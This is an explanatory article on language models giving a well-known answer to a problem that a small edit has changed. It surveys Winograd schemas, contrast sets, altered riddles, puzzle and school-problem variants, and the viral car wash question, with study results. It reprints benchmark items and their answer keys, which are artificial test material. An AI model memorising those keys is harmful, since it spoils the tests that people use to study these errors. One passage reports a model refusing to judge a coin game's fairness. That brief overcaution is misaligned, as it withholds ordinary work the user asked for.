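# When a small edit changes the meaning and a language model misses it: familiar-pattern errors in text and code, and the case for human review

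## What the failure is and how it is tested

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to predict what text comes next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Researchers have documented that these models make familiar-pattern errors, which are easy to overlook. In such an error, the model receives a problem that closely resembles a well-known one and gives the well-known answer, even though a small change has made that answer wrong.

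The change can be a single word. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), used this pair as a test for computers because the right answers are obvious to people.

Edits to programs can be just as small. Suppose an online shop that sells only to adults checks ages, in whole years, with the line `if age >= 18`, which accepts anyone 18 or older. Removing the equals sign gives `if age > 18`, which accepts only customers 19 or older. The edit changes the result only for 18-year-olds, who can no longer buy. A model that says the edited line lets 18-year-olds buy has described the more common rule instead of the one in the code.

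The way developers train a language model helps explain such errors. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that did follow slightly more probable next time. After many adjustments, the model reproduces the regularities of its training text, including those between questions and answers. If a certain wording has nearly always come before a certain answer, the wording alone makes that answer probable. This is only the basic account, because most developers then train their models further to follow instructions or to solve problems with checkable answers.

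*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a pronoun that a program can resolve from wording alone. Joe has sold his house and bought a new one a few miles away, and he will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. A program can correctly choose the old house without understanding what selling a house involves, because "moving out of his old house" is a far more common phrase than "moving out of his new house". In May 2021 Google reported 481,000 results for the first and 2 for the second. The common phrase is a surface cue, meaning a word, number or layout that usually accompanies a certain answer but does not determine it. If Joe had disliked the new house and gone back to the old one, the same cue would give the wrong answer. Memorisation is a more extreme case, in which the model has stored some training text closely enough to reproduce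 it, or its usual answer.

### Two kinds of edit

Whether a model should change its answer depends on what the edit did to the problem.

| Kind of edit | Correct answer | Example in a sentence | Example in code | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-changing | Changes | "too big" becomes "too small" | `age >= 18` becomes `age > 18` | it keeps the old answer or gives another wrong one |
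| Meaning-preserving | Stays the same | "too big" becomes "too large" | `age >= 18` becomes `18 <= age` | it drops the correct answer |

A model makes a familiar-pattern error only if an edit changes the meaning of a problem and the model gives the old answer, or another answer that fits the old version. A model that uses the new number but multiplies incorrectly has made an arithmetic error instead. When an edit preserves the meaning, the familiar answer is still correct, and a model that abandons it has made a different kind of error, caused by the change in wording.

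Rewording is still a useful check for memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, many of them online. Scores dropped most in law and ethics, where the study had also found the most questions online. That fits memorisation, but a drop alone does not establish it. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased pronoun questions like the trophy sentence and found that several families of models scored lower. Its analysis suggested that memorisation did not fully explain the lower scores.

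Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems. They ran each model with and without reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They started with problems that each model could solve without those steps and edited the same problems in two ways, by changing one number or by paraphrasing the text. On the English problems with a changed number, the models gave the old answer in 27 to 32% of cases with reasoning off and in 16 to 25% with it on. On the paraphrases, their accuracy was 70 to 86% with reasoning off and 99 to 100% with it on.

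These percentages overstate how often the models kept an old answer. Liu and colleagues allowed ten attempts per problem and counted a problem if any attempt matched the old answer. A check with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also indicated that the original answer was still correct for about 10% of the changed problems. Subtracting those lowers the English figure with reasoning on to very roughly 6 to 15%. The models probably still relied on the old answer in some cases, at least with reasoning off, but in most cases they worked out the new problem.

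### Why single items are not enough

A model that answers "the trophy" to any question about trophies and suitcases gets full marks on a test that contains only the "big" sentence. The examiner cannot tell whether the model worked out which object caused the problem or repeated a stored answer, because both give the same word. Adding other familiar questions does not help, because the model may have a stored answer for each.

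Adding the "small" sentence helps. The two sentences are paired items, which means they differ by one small edit and have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must get one wrong. Paired scoring checks whether the answer changed when it should have, most simply by giving credit only if both answers are right.

On questions with two possible answers, a model that ignores the edited word scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% on single items, but it gets both halves right in a quarter of the pairs. Single-item accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two. A pair score well below 25% is a sign that a model is giving both versions the same answer. Pairs also reveal the opposite error, where a model treats every familiar question as a trick and gets the unedited version wrong.

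When a model answers both the original and the edited version correctly, this shows only that it did not apply one stored answer to both. It may still have used a separate stored answer for each, or relied on a surface cue in the edited word, and both possibilities have mattered in practice.

### From water jars to contrast sets

The psychologist A. S. Luchins studied a similar error in people in 1942. He asked them to measure out a target amount of water using three jars of different sizes. *Mind the Trap*, a later study that adapted his problems, gives typical numbers. In a practice problem with jars of 31, 61 and 12 units and a target of 6, the solver fills the 61 jar, then pours off 31 once and 12 twice. The same method solves several practice problems in a row. It also solves the "critical" problem that follows, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, but 23 minus 3 is much quicker.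 In the final "extinction" problem, with jars of 14, 39 and 8 and a target of 6, the method gives 9, and the only solution is 14 minus 8.

*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) reports that college freshmen in one of Luchins's groups used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two critical problems. Luchins called this tendency to persist with a practised solution when the problem no longer calls for it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. The long method still produced the right amount of water, so the 77% is not an error rate. The extinction problem, where the practised method fails, is a closer parallel to a familiar-pattern error.

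Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, reran the experiment with 81 students. Among students with no practice, 95% solved the extinction problem, compared with 43% of those who had done 40 practice problems. Luchins had claimed that practice beyond a single problem made no difference. These results contradict that claim, though the groups were small and the decline appeared only at 20 or more practice problems.

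The term now also appears in research on language models, for example in the subtitle of *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023). It fits some studies better than others. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on mathematics and inferred a mental set from the number of steps they needed, but a model can take more steps without persisting with a method that no longer works. Also, Luchins's subjects got their practice minutes before the test, whereas a model's usual answers come mostly from its training.

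Winograd schemas applied the paired design to testing computers. They are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis included a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". "They" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011, and a 2012 paper with Davis and Morgenstern set out the rules. Changing one word had to reverse the answer, so that a program relying on word order would get one version wrong. The rules also excluded pairs that could be solved from vocabulary alone. For example, "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" was too easy because pills cannot be pregnant. Levesque and colleagues thought a large collection of English text would be of little help, as long as nobody had posted the answers on the web.

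For some years, systems did poorly on the test. At its only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58%, even though the pronoun problems were not paired. By November 2019, a language model had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences, where people score around 95%. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for a test of commonsense reasoning.

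The schemas came in pairs, but researchers had marked each sentence separately, which made the success look larger than it was. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rescored RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model without a reasoning mode, after training it on a large set of similar questions. It got 89.7% of single sentences right but only 79.4% of pairs. These percentages match 28 wrong sentences out of 272 and 28 failed pairs out of 136. If those counts are right, every failed pair contained exactly one wrong sentence, which means that in about a fifth of the pairs the model chose the same noun both times and the special word had no effect on its answer.

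Some of the correct pairs were doubtful too. Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the sentences, which left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and asked the model to choose between the missing nouns. The model still solved 40.4% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing, so the sentences still contained surface cues despite their careful design. They also noted that the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, included some of the questions, which violated the proviso about answers on the web.

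Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea beyond pronouns. For each of ten existing test sets, experts, usually the people who had built the set, edited items by hand so that the correct answer would typically change. For example, they changed "at least one" to "exactly one" and "shortest" to "longest". An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts did not look for the weaknesses of a particular model. Adversarial examples do target a model, altering the input so that the model's answer changes although the correct one does not.

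The models of the time, all without reasoning modes, scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items in all ten cases. For four test sets, the researchers also tested themselves on items that other team members had edited.

| Test set | Model: original items | Model: edited items | Model: every item in a set right | People: original items | People: edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (is a film review positive?) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
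| PERSPECTRUM (is an argument for or against a claim?) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (who or what does a passage refer to?) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (what follows in a new situation?) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The scales differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. In each row the model's score fell more than people's did, so the edited items were probably not just harder. People still lost nearly 7 points on Quoref. The clearest sign of an ignored edit came from a program that analyses grammar. It had to decide whether "with" belongs to the verb or the noun in phrases like "demanded talks with great urgency" and "demanded talks with local US commanders". It got both versions right in 17.3% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing between the two options for each version.

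Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets can reveal failures but cannot prove a model has none, because nobody can write out every possible edit. The method also depends on people agreeing about what an edit does. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and identifies the labels as their weak point, because native speakers do not always see the contrast that the test's author intended.

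Contrast sets are still in use, and strong models now pass some of them. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) built pairs of messages in mixed Hindi and English to test whether a program can tell a misogynistic slur from a sentence that quotes or condemns one. Simpler programs labelled up to 93% of single messages correctly but were consistent on at most 82% of pairs. A strong language model with a suitable prompt got the highest possible score.

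## Riddles and school problems with one condition changed

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The traditional explanation is that his horse is called Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, it needs no such explanation, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still answers that the horse is called Friday has made a familiar-pattern error.

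Famous riddles suit this kind of test because many copies of them are online with their solutions. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles online and reworded each to remove the trick. They call the result a "riddle riddle", a question that looks like a riddle but has a plain answer. Their introductory example is the Friday cowboy, but in the pair they tested, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night, and leaves on Sunday in one version and on Monday in the other.

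Some of the other edits are just as small. In one riddle, six people each take one egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left over. Other edits are larger, such as changing a riddle about something with cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish (a map) so that it describes something with all six (Earth).

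### What models and people answered

Fascendini and colleagues ran each of the 60 items ten times on each of nine models, always in a fresh conversation, for a total of 5,400 answers. The prompt called the items word problems and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who independently marked 240 of them. For comparison, 100 adults at Princeton University each wrote answers to three real riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

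The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column instead shows the percentage of the 30 real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word in a separate memorisation test.

| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Difference | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | −10.0 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | −17.4 | 10 |
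| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | −22.8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | −23.0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | −38.7 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | −42.7 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | −43.2 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | −47.3 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | −63.1 | 43 |
| All nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | −34.2 | |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | +30.0 | |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, although they are easier than the originals if read literally. People did much better on them. Averaging over both kinds of riddle would have hidden this difference, because the averages are about 68% for the models and 66% for people.

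The markers also recorded whether each answer took the question at face value or relied on a trick, such as a pun or an unusual reading. Tricks appeared in 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, or roughly 45% of all their answers to those riddles, which suggests that the models erred by looking for a trick that was not there. People occasionally did this too, using a trick in 11.6% of their answers to altered riddles. The 90.8% may include some errors that did not come from a familiar pattern, because a model can invent a new trick instead of repeating the old one.

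Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on real riddles and the worst on altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues did not report how often a model solved both riddles in a pair, but Opus 4.6 can have done so for at most about a third of the pairs, because it solved only about a third of the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored just 10 points lower on altered riddles than on real ones. With only 30 pairs, small differences between models mean little, but Gemini's lead on the altered riddles is large. A regression that accounted for riddle difficulty put its accuracy on them between 85 and 95%, while the upper limit for every other model was below 75%.

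Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may be partly due to reasoning before it answered. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models used a reasoning mode, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5. They ran the other models on default settings, which may have allowed Gemini some reasoning. A later section examines whether reasoning modes remove such errors.

### Memory of the original riddle

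If the models were recalling the real riddles, the riddles they remembered best should have been the easiest in their original form and the hardest once altered. To check this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of a real riddle and asked for the rest word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the true ending, and counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim. They chose 40% after a trial run because shorter openings often fit several riddles and longer ones leave little to complete except a stock question like "How is that possible?"

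All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", whose answer is an echo. There were some other riddles that no model completed. Models that could complete more of the riddles also solved more of them.

When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. (The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.) A model with a 50% chance of solving each version would go to about 59% on the original and about 43% on the altered one. A general difference in ability between models would not produce this pattern, because it should move both scores in the same direction.

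The effect is moderate, however, and memory of the wording clearly does not explain all the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each complete 43% of the riddles, yet Claude scored 34.6% on the altered versions and Gemini scored 86.0%. A model can evidently memorize a riddle and still answer the altered version correctly. Qwen3.5 could complete only one riddle and still lost 23 points. It may have known the answers without the exact wording, or the form of a riddle may have been enough to prompt a trick answer. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

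### Limits of the comparison with people

The participants came from a university pool and received course credit or ten dollars. Each saw only six items, so each item received about ten human answers. Participants had unlimited time, whereas the models had to give a definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation.

The comparison between people and models is also limited because most participants had apparently never seen these riddles before. Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from participants who were already familiar with an item, but this removed only 8 of 600 answers. The participants' 50.5% on real riddles therefore measures how well people solve them without recalling the answer, while the models' 84.9% includes riddles they had memorized.

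This affects the altered riddles too. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the horse called Friday has no remembered answer to repeat. The 80.5% shows that the altered questions are clear enough for most people to answer, but not that people who know the originals would notice the edits. In the water-jar experiments described earlier, people who had practised one method did far worse than unpractised people on a problem where that method no longer worked.

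Some riddles also have more than one defensible answer. The cowboy who leaves on Sunday could have arrived just after midnight and left later that morning, with no horse involved. A horse called Sunday could also carry him out of town on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per item but decided to accept logically valid alternatives. The figures above use that rule. When only one answer counted, people scored 36.7% on real riddles and 77.4% on altered ones, and the models still did worse on the altered set.

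Even the longer answer key can be disputed. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. The altered version has four fish, and the key accepts only "four people" as the answer. But four fish are also enough for three people to have one each, so the old answer still fits the wording. A few such items would make the models look somewhat worse than they are, but could hardly account for a gap of 34 points.

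### Puzzles that need a new solution

The altered questions in *The Riddle Riddle* usually need only a literal reading. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes logic and probability puzzles that have to be worked out. Its 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles each change a number, a constraint or another detail so that the final answer is different. "Phantom recall" is the paper's term for when a model reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits.

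One of the puzzles places an ant at each corner of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the question is how likely two ants are to collide head-on. The ants avoid a collision in only two of the eight equally likely combinations of directions, when all three walk clockwise or all three walk anticlockwise, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and the probability is 0.

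Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families all answered 3/4. One model's answer included a note that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". It had detected the unusual wording and replaced it with the usual one. A person might do the same, because picking one particular direction at random makes little sense and the variant looks like a writing mistake.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. On the 149 variants, the six closed models, released between October 2024 and May 2025, had these scores:

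| Model | Reasoning mode | Correct variants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 48.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Off | 46.3 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 29.5 |

Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% (Mistral 7B) and 49.7% (Qwen 2.5 7B).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no scores for people solving the puzzles. Their "human" figures are the marks that three people gave to the models' answers. The study therefore does not support the claim in its abstract that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants.

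The answer keys make the scores harder to interpret. In one variant, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot day in heavy rain. The dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, while the man is soaked. In the original riddle, the solution is that the river is frozen. For the variant, the correct answer in the key is that the dog is bald, and markers accepted only answers that matched the key, even if another explanation was plausible. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues recognised that some variants were too open and rewrote 43 of them with a narrower question. For this one, they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely.

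Not every wrong answer matched the original puzzle's solution, either. In one variant of the water jug puzzle, a jug already contains the required four litres, so no pours are needed. One model answered "1", which is neither correct nor the original solution. The study classifies reasoning steps by type of logical fault and does not count how many final answers matched the original puzzle. The 40% of variants that o3 got wrong is therefore an upper limit on its familiar-pattern errors.

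### School problems with a shifted condition

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to problems like those in primary-school homework and collections of brain teasers. Their test set, RoR-Bench, is in Chinese and contains 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs about images. Seventeen people collected and edited the originals, and five of them and one other person checked the results. Each edited problem had to look almost the same as the original, have a single reasonable answer and require a different method, so changing only the numbers was not enough.

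In one example, a boat that moves at 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours traveling downstream on a river flowing at 3 km/h, and the task is to find how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 144 km at 18 km/h going downstream and returns at 12 km/h, so the return takes 12 hours. The edited problem replaces "traveling" with "drifting". A drifting boat moves only as fast as the water, so it covers 24 km in 8 hours and needs 2 hours to return. OpenAI's o1, in reasoning mode, calculated 18 km/h, 144 km and 12 hours for both versions. It gave the same wrong answer when the verb was "floating", but it detected the difference when the problem used both words together.

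Yan and colleagues ran each problem five times, with GPT-4o marking the answers. These are some of the results for text problems, as average percentages correct:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Original | Edited | Edited, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | On | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | On | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o3-mini (high) | On | 86.0 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
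| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | Off | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 72.9 | 21.3 | 27.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Off | 35.3 | 13.2 | 13.5 |

No model did better than o1 on the edited problems. Scores fell by an average of 52 points across all models tested. Part of that drop arises because the collectors chose originals that leading models could already solve, but that choice does not explain the low scores on the edited problems. On most of those, o1 failed all five attempts, so its errors were not just occasional slips.

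The last row fits poorly with *PHANTOM RECALL*. Qwen 2.5 7B has the lowest scores in RoR-Bench, far below GPT-4o, yet it beat GPT-4o by 20 points on the puzzle variants. A model's rank on such tests apparently depends a good deal on which puzzles the researchers chose and how they ran and marked the tests.

As the ants example suggested, a model may treat the edit as a typing error and answer the question it thinks the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problem contained no mistakes and that they should follow its literal meaning. Scores on edited problems rose by about 5 points on average and by 11 for o1 and GPT-4.5 (final column of the table), so silent correction probably explains some of the errors, but most remained. The instruction also worsened some models' performance. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and in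 one case it refused to judge whether a coin game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

In 32 of the edited text problems, the change left no solution. In one, the solver must say which way the smoke blows from an electric locomotive, and in another, find a ball of different weight with an inaccurate balance. The correct response is to say that the question has no answer. Without extra instructions, o1 did so in 13.8% of attempts, the best result among the leading models, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 3.1%. Leaving these problems out would raise o1's score on edited problems only from about 30% to 34%, so they are not the main reason the overall scores are low.

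Yan and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-4o, which they used to mark the answers. Even when given the correct answer, it sometimes disputed the problem instead of marking the student's answer, unless they instructed it not to question the answer key.

RoR-Bench shares two weaknesses with *PHANTOM RECALL*. The main results include no score for people, and the marking records whether an answer was right but not whether a wrong answer matched the answer to the original problem. The boat example is a clear familiar-pattern error because o1 reproduced the old calculation line by line, but the share of such errors across the whole test set is unknown.

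### Changing the numbers and keeping the problem

Yan and colleagues excluded edits that changed only the numbers because they believed models handle new numbers well. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) found a simple problem where models did not: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" If they all share the same parents, his sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1.

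They made four versions of this "Alice in Wonderland" problem by using different numbers, none above 7. The correct answer depends on M, but the method and the difficulty stay the same, so a model that has worked out the method should do about equally well on all four. Over 60 attempts per version, however, GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern persisted when the prompt asked the model to think carefully. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o gave the right answer 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other models in the main comparison, all from 2024 or earlier and without reasoning modes, averaged below 40%, and some never gave the right answer.

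Nezhurina and colleagues then asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The models handled these well whatever the numbers. The answer to the question about girls is also M + 1, so the models could evidently count Alice among the girls and do the addition. But they did not reliably work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

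This design tests something different from the altered riddles. Large swings between equivalent versions show that a model has no dependable method for the problem, even if it gets one version right every time. They do not show a familiar-pattern error, because no version is well known enough for the model to be repeating its answer. An altered riddle has a well-known original, so a researcher can check whether the model repeated the original's answer. But a low score on altered items alone could also come from the kind of instability that Nezhurina and colleagues measured. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record what the wrong answers were, as Fascendini and colleagues did by classifying the reasoning and Liu and colleagues did by counting repeats of the old number.

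Reasoning models were better on average but uneven. On a version about male and female friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their scores varied widely depending on the numbers in the problem. Two other OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% across this version and two harder ones, with little variation. The most extreme case was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 0.3% on the friends problem. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

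Nezhurina and colleagues were also concerned that a published test stops working once its items enter the training data. They released the Alice problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly all versions of it, including one in which Bob took Alice's place. Its performance dropped sharply on a closely related, then-unpublished problem featuring both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into the training data, although a month is a short time for that.

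To see whether a leak could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect on most versions but stayed low on the problem with both children. This shows what a leak would do but doesn't prove that one occurred. The same risk applies to the 30 riddle pairs, because Fascendini and colleagues published them with their answer keys.

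## The car wash question and one-word edits to everyday requests

In February 2026 many people told chatbots that they wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many chatbots recommended walking. The question is a variation on ordinary questions about short trips, rather than on a famous riddle, and walking is sensible advice for most of those trips. Changing the errand from buying coffee to washing a car reverses the answer.

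The question was already popular by 13 February, when the Taiwanese news site ETtoday covered it in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026). The article described a screenshot from X in which ChatGPT recommended walking, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. When a Taiwanese internet personality repeated the question, ChatGPT again said to walk. Gemini told him to drive and asked whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis. Two days later, Mastodon user Kévin posted that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral had all recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on the discussion site Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

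IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes two reactions. Sceptics took the answers as confirmation that the models are not intelligent, while defenders said the question left too much unsaid. The defenders have a small point, since the question does not say where the car is. But few people asking it would have already left their car at the car wash.

### Fifty-three models and a poll

The most widely cited test is Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, from 19 February. It came days after the question spread, so the question is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Wunderlich works for Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. He asked 53 models the question and required each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On the first attempt, 11 chose "drive". He then asked every model ten more times.

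| Correct answers in ten runs | Models | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including Kimi K2.5 (5), Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and DeepSeek v3.2 (1) |
| 0 | 33 | Including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

Some of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving on the first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in all of the next ten runs but recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, which is close to the right reason to drive, but still recommended walking.

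Wunderlich left every model on its default settings, so some used a reasoning mode and others did not. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted by IBM, said the failing models were typically small or had "thinking" switched off. The ten-run results only partly fit this explanation. Grok-4-1 scored 8 out of 10 with reasoning and 0 without. However, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2 and Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0, while the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right every time.

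The polling company Rapidata gave about 10,000 people the same question and the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better. The comparison is loose because each person answered once and each model ten times. A model that got 7 out of 10 right could have a true rate anywhere from about 35 to 93%. Wunderlich describes the respondents as having two buttons and no time to think. The poll results don't distinguish careless taps from answers by people who pictured the car already at the car wash, so 71.5% probably underestimates how many people would answer correctly if they paid attention.

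Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, since Wunderlich's article recommends the company's tools for adding context to prompts as a way to make models more reliable. He does offer the data from every run for download.

*The Carwash Test*, by chorrocks, reports an informal run on 22 March in which 8 of 20 configurations of nine systems still failed a similar question. The surrounding text also matters. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given one structured prompt alone, but only 0 to 30% of the time when that prompt was inside a longer one. A later section discusses such prompts as remedies.

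### Distance against the need for the car

A count of right answers does not show what a model's choice depends on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined this in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They added "Final:" after the question and read off the probability that each model gave to WALK and to DRIVE as the next word. Their score is the difference between the logarithms:

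s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A positive score means walking is more probable than driving. At +2.3, walking is about ten times as probable, and −2.3 means the reverse. The models wrote no text before the score was taken, so the results describe their preferences without any written-out reasoning.

At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking for all six wordings of the car wash question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, with an average of −2.4.

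Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is right if the shop is near. If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, its car wash score would stay below zero at every distance. If it treated the car as one consideration among several, the car wash score would fall with distance just as the coffee score does, only from a lower starting point. All seven models followed the second pattern. These three show how it works:

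| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average shift | Coffee: first distance favouring driving | Car wash: first distance favouring driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

When the errand is washing the car, Qwen3-32B shifts towards driving, but not enough to outweigh the short distance, and it still prefers to walk to a car wash one kilometre away. GPT-OSS-120B shifts by a similar amount, but its preference for walking is weak in general. It hardly prefers walking even for a coffee 10 metres away, so the shift is enough to make it correctly prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. In Wunderlich's test, where it had to write a reason, the same model was right only once in ten runs.

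Li and colleagues call the shift roughly constant, but for some models it varies more than this suggests. Qwen3-8B's two scores differ by 8.8 at 10 metres, compared with an average shift of 4.9. This variation does not affect the more important result that distance influences the answer to a question where it should not matter.

They repeated the sweep with a petrol station and a tyre shop and found similar curves. The tyre question is a poor choice, though, because the user has a flat tyre and the answer key lists driving as correct. Elsewhere in the same study, they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that cannot be done.

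### From one question to a hundred pairs

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 everyday prompts. In 142 basic scenarios, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one option, but an unstated requirement rules it out. The researchers ran 14 models ten times on each prompt, and another model graded the answers.

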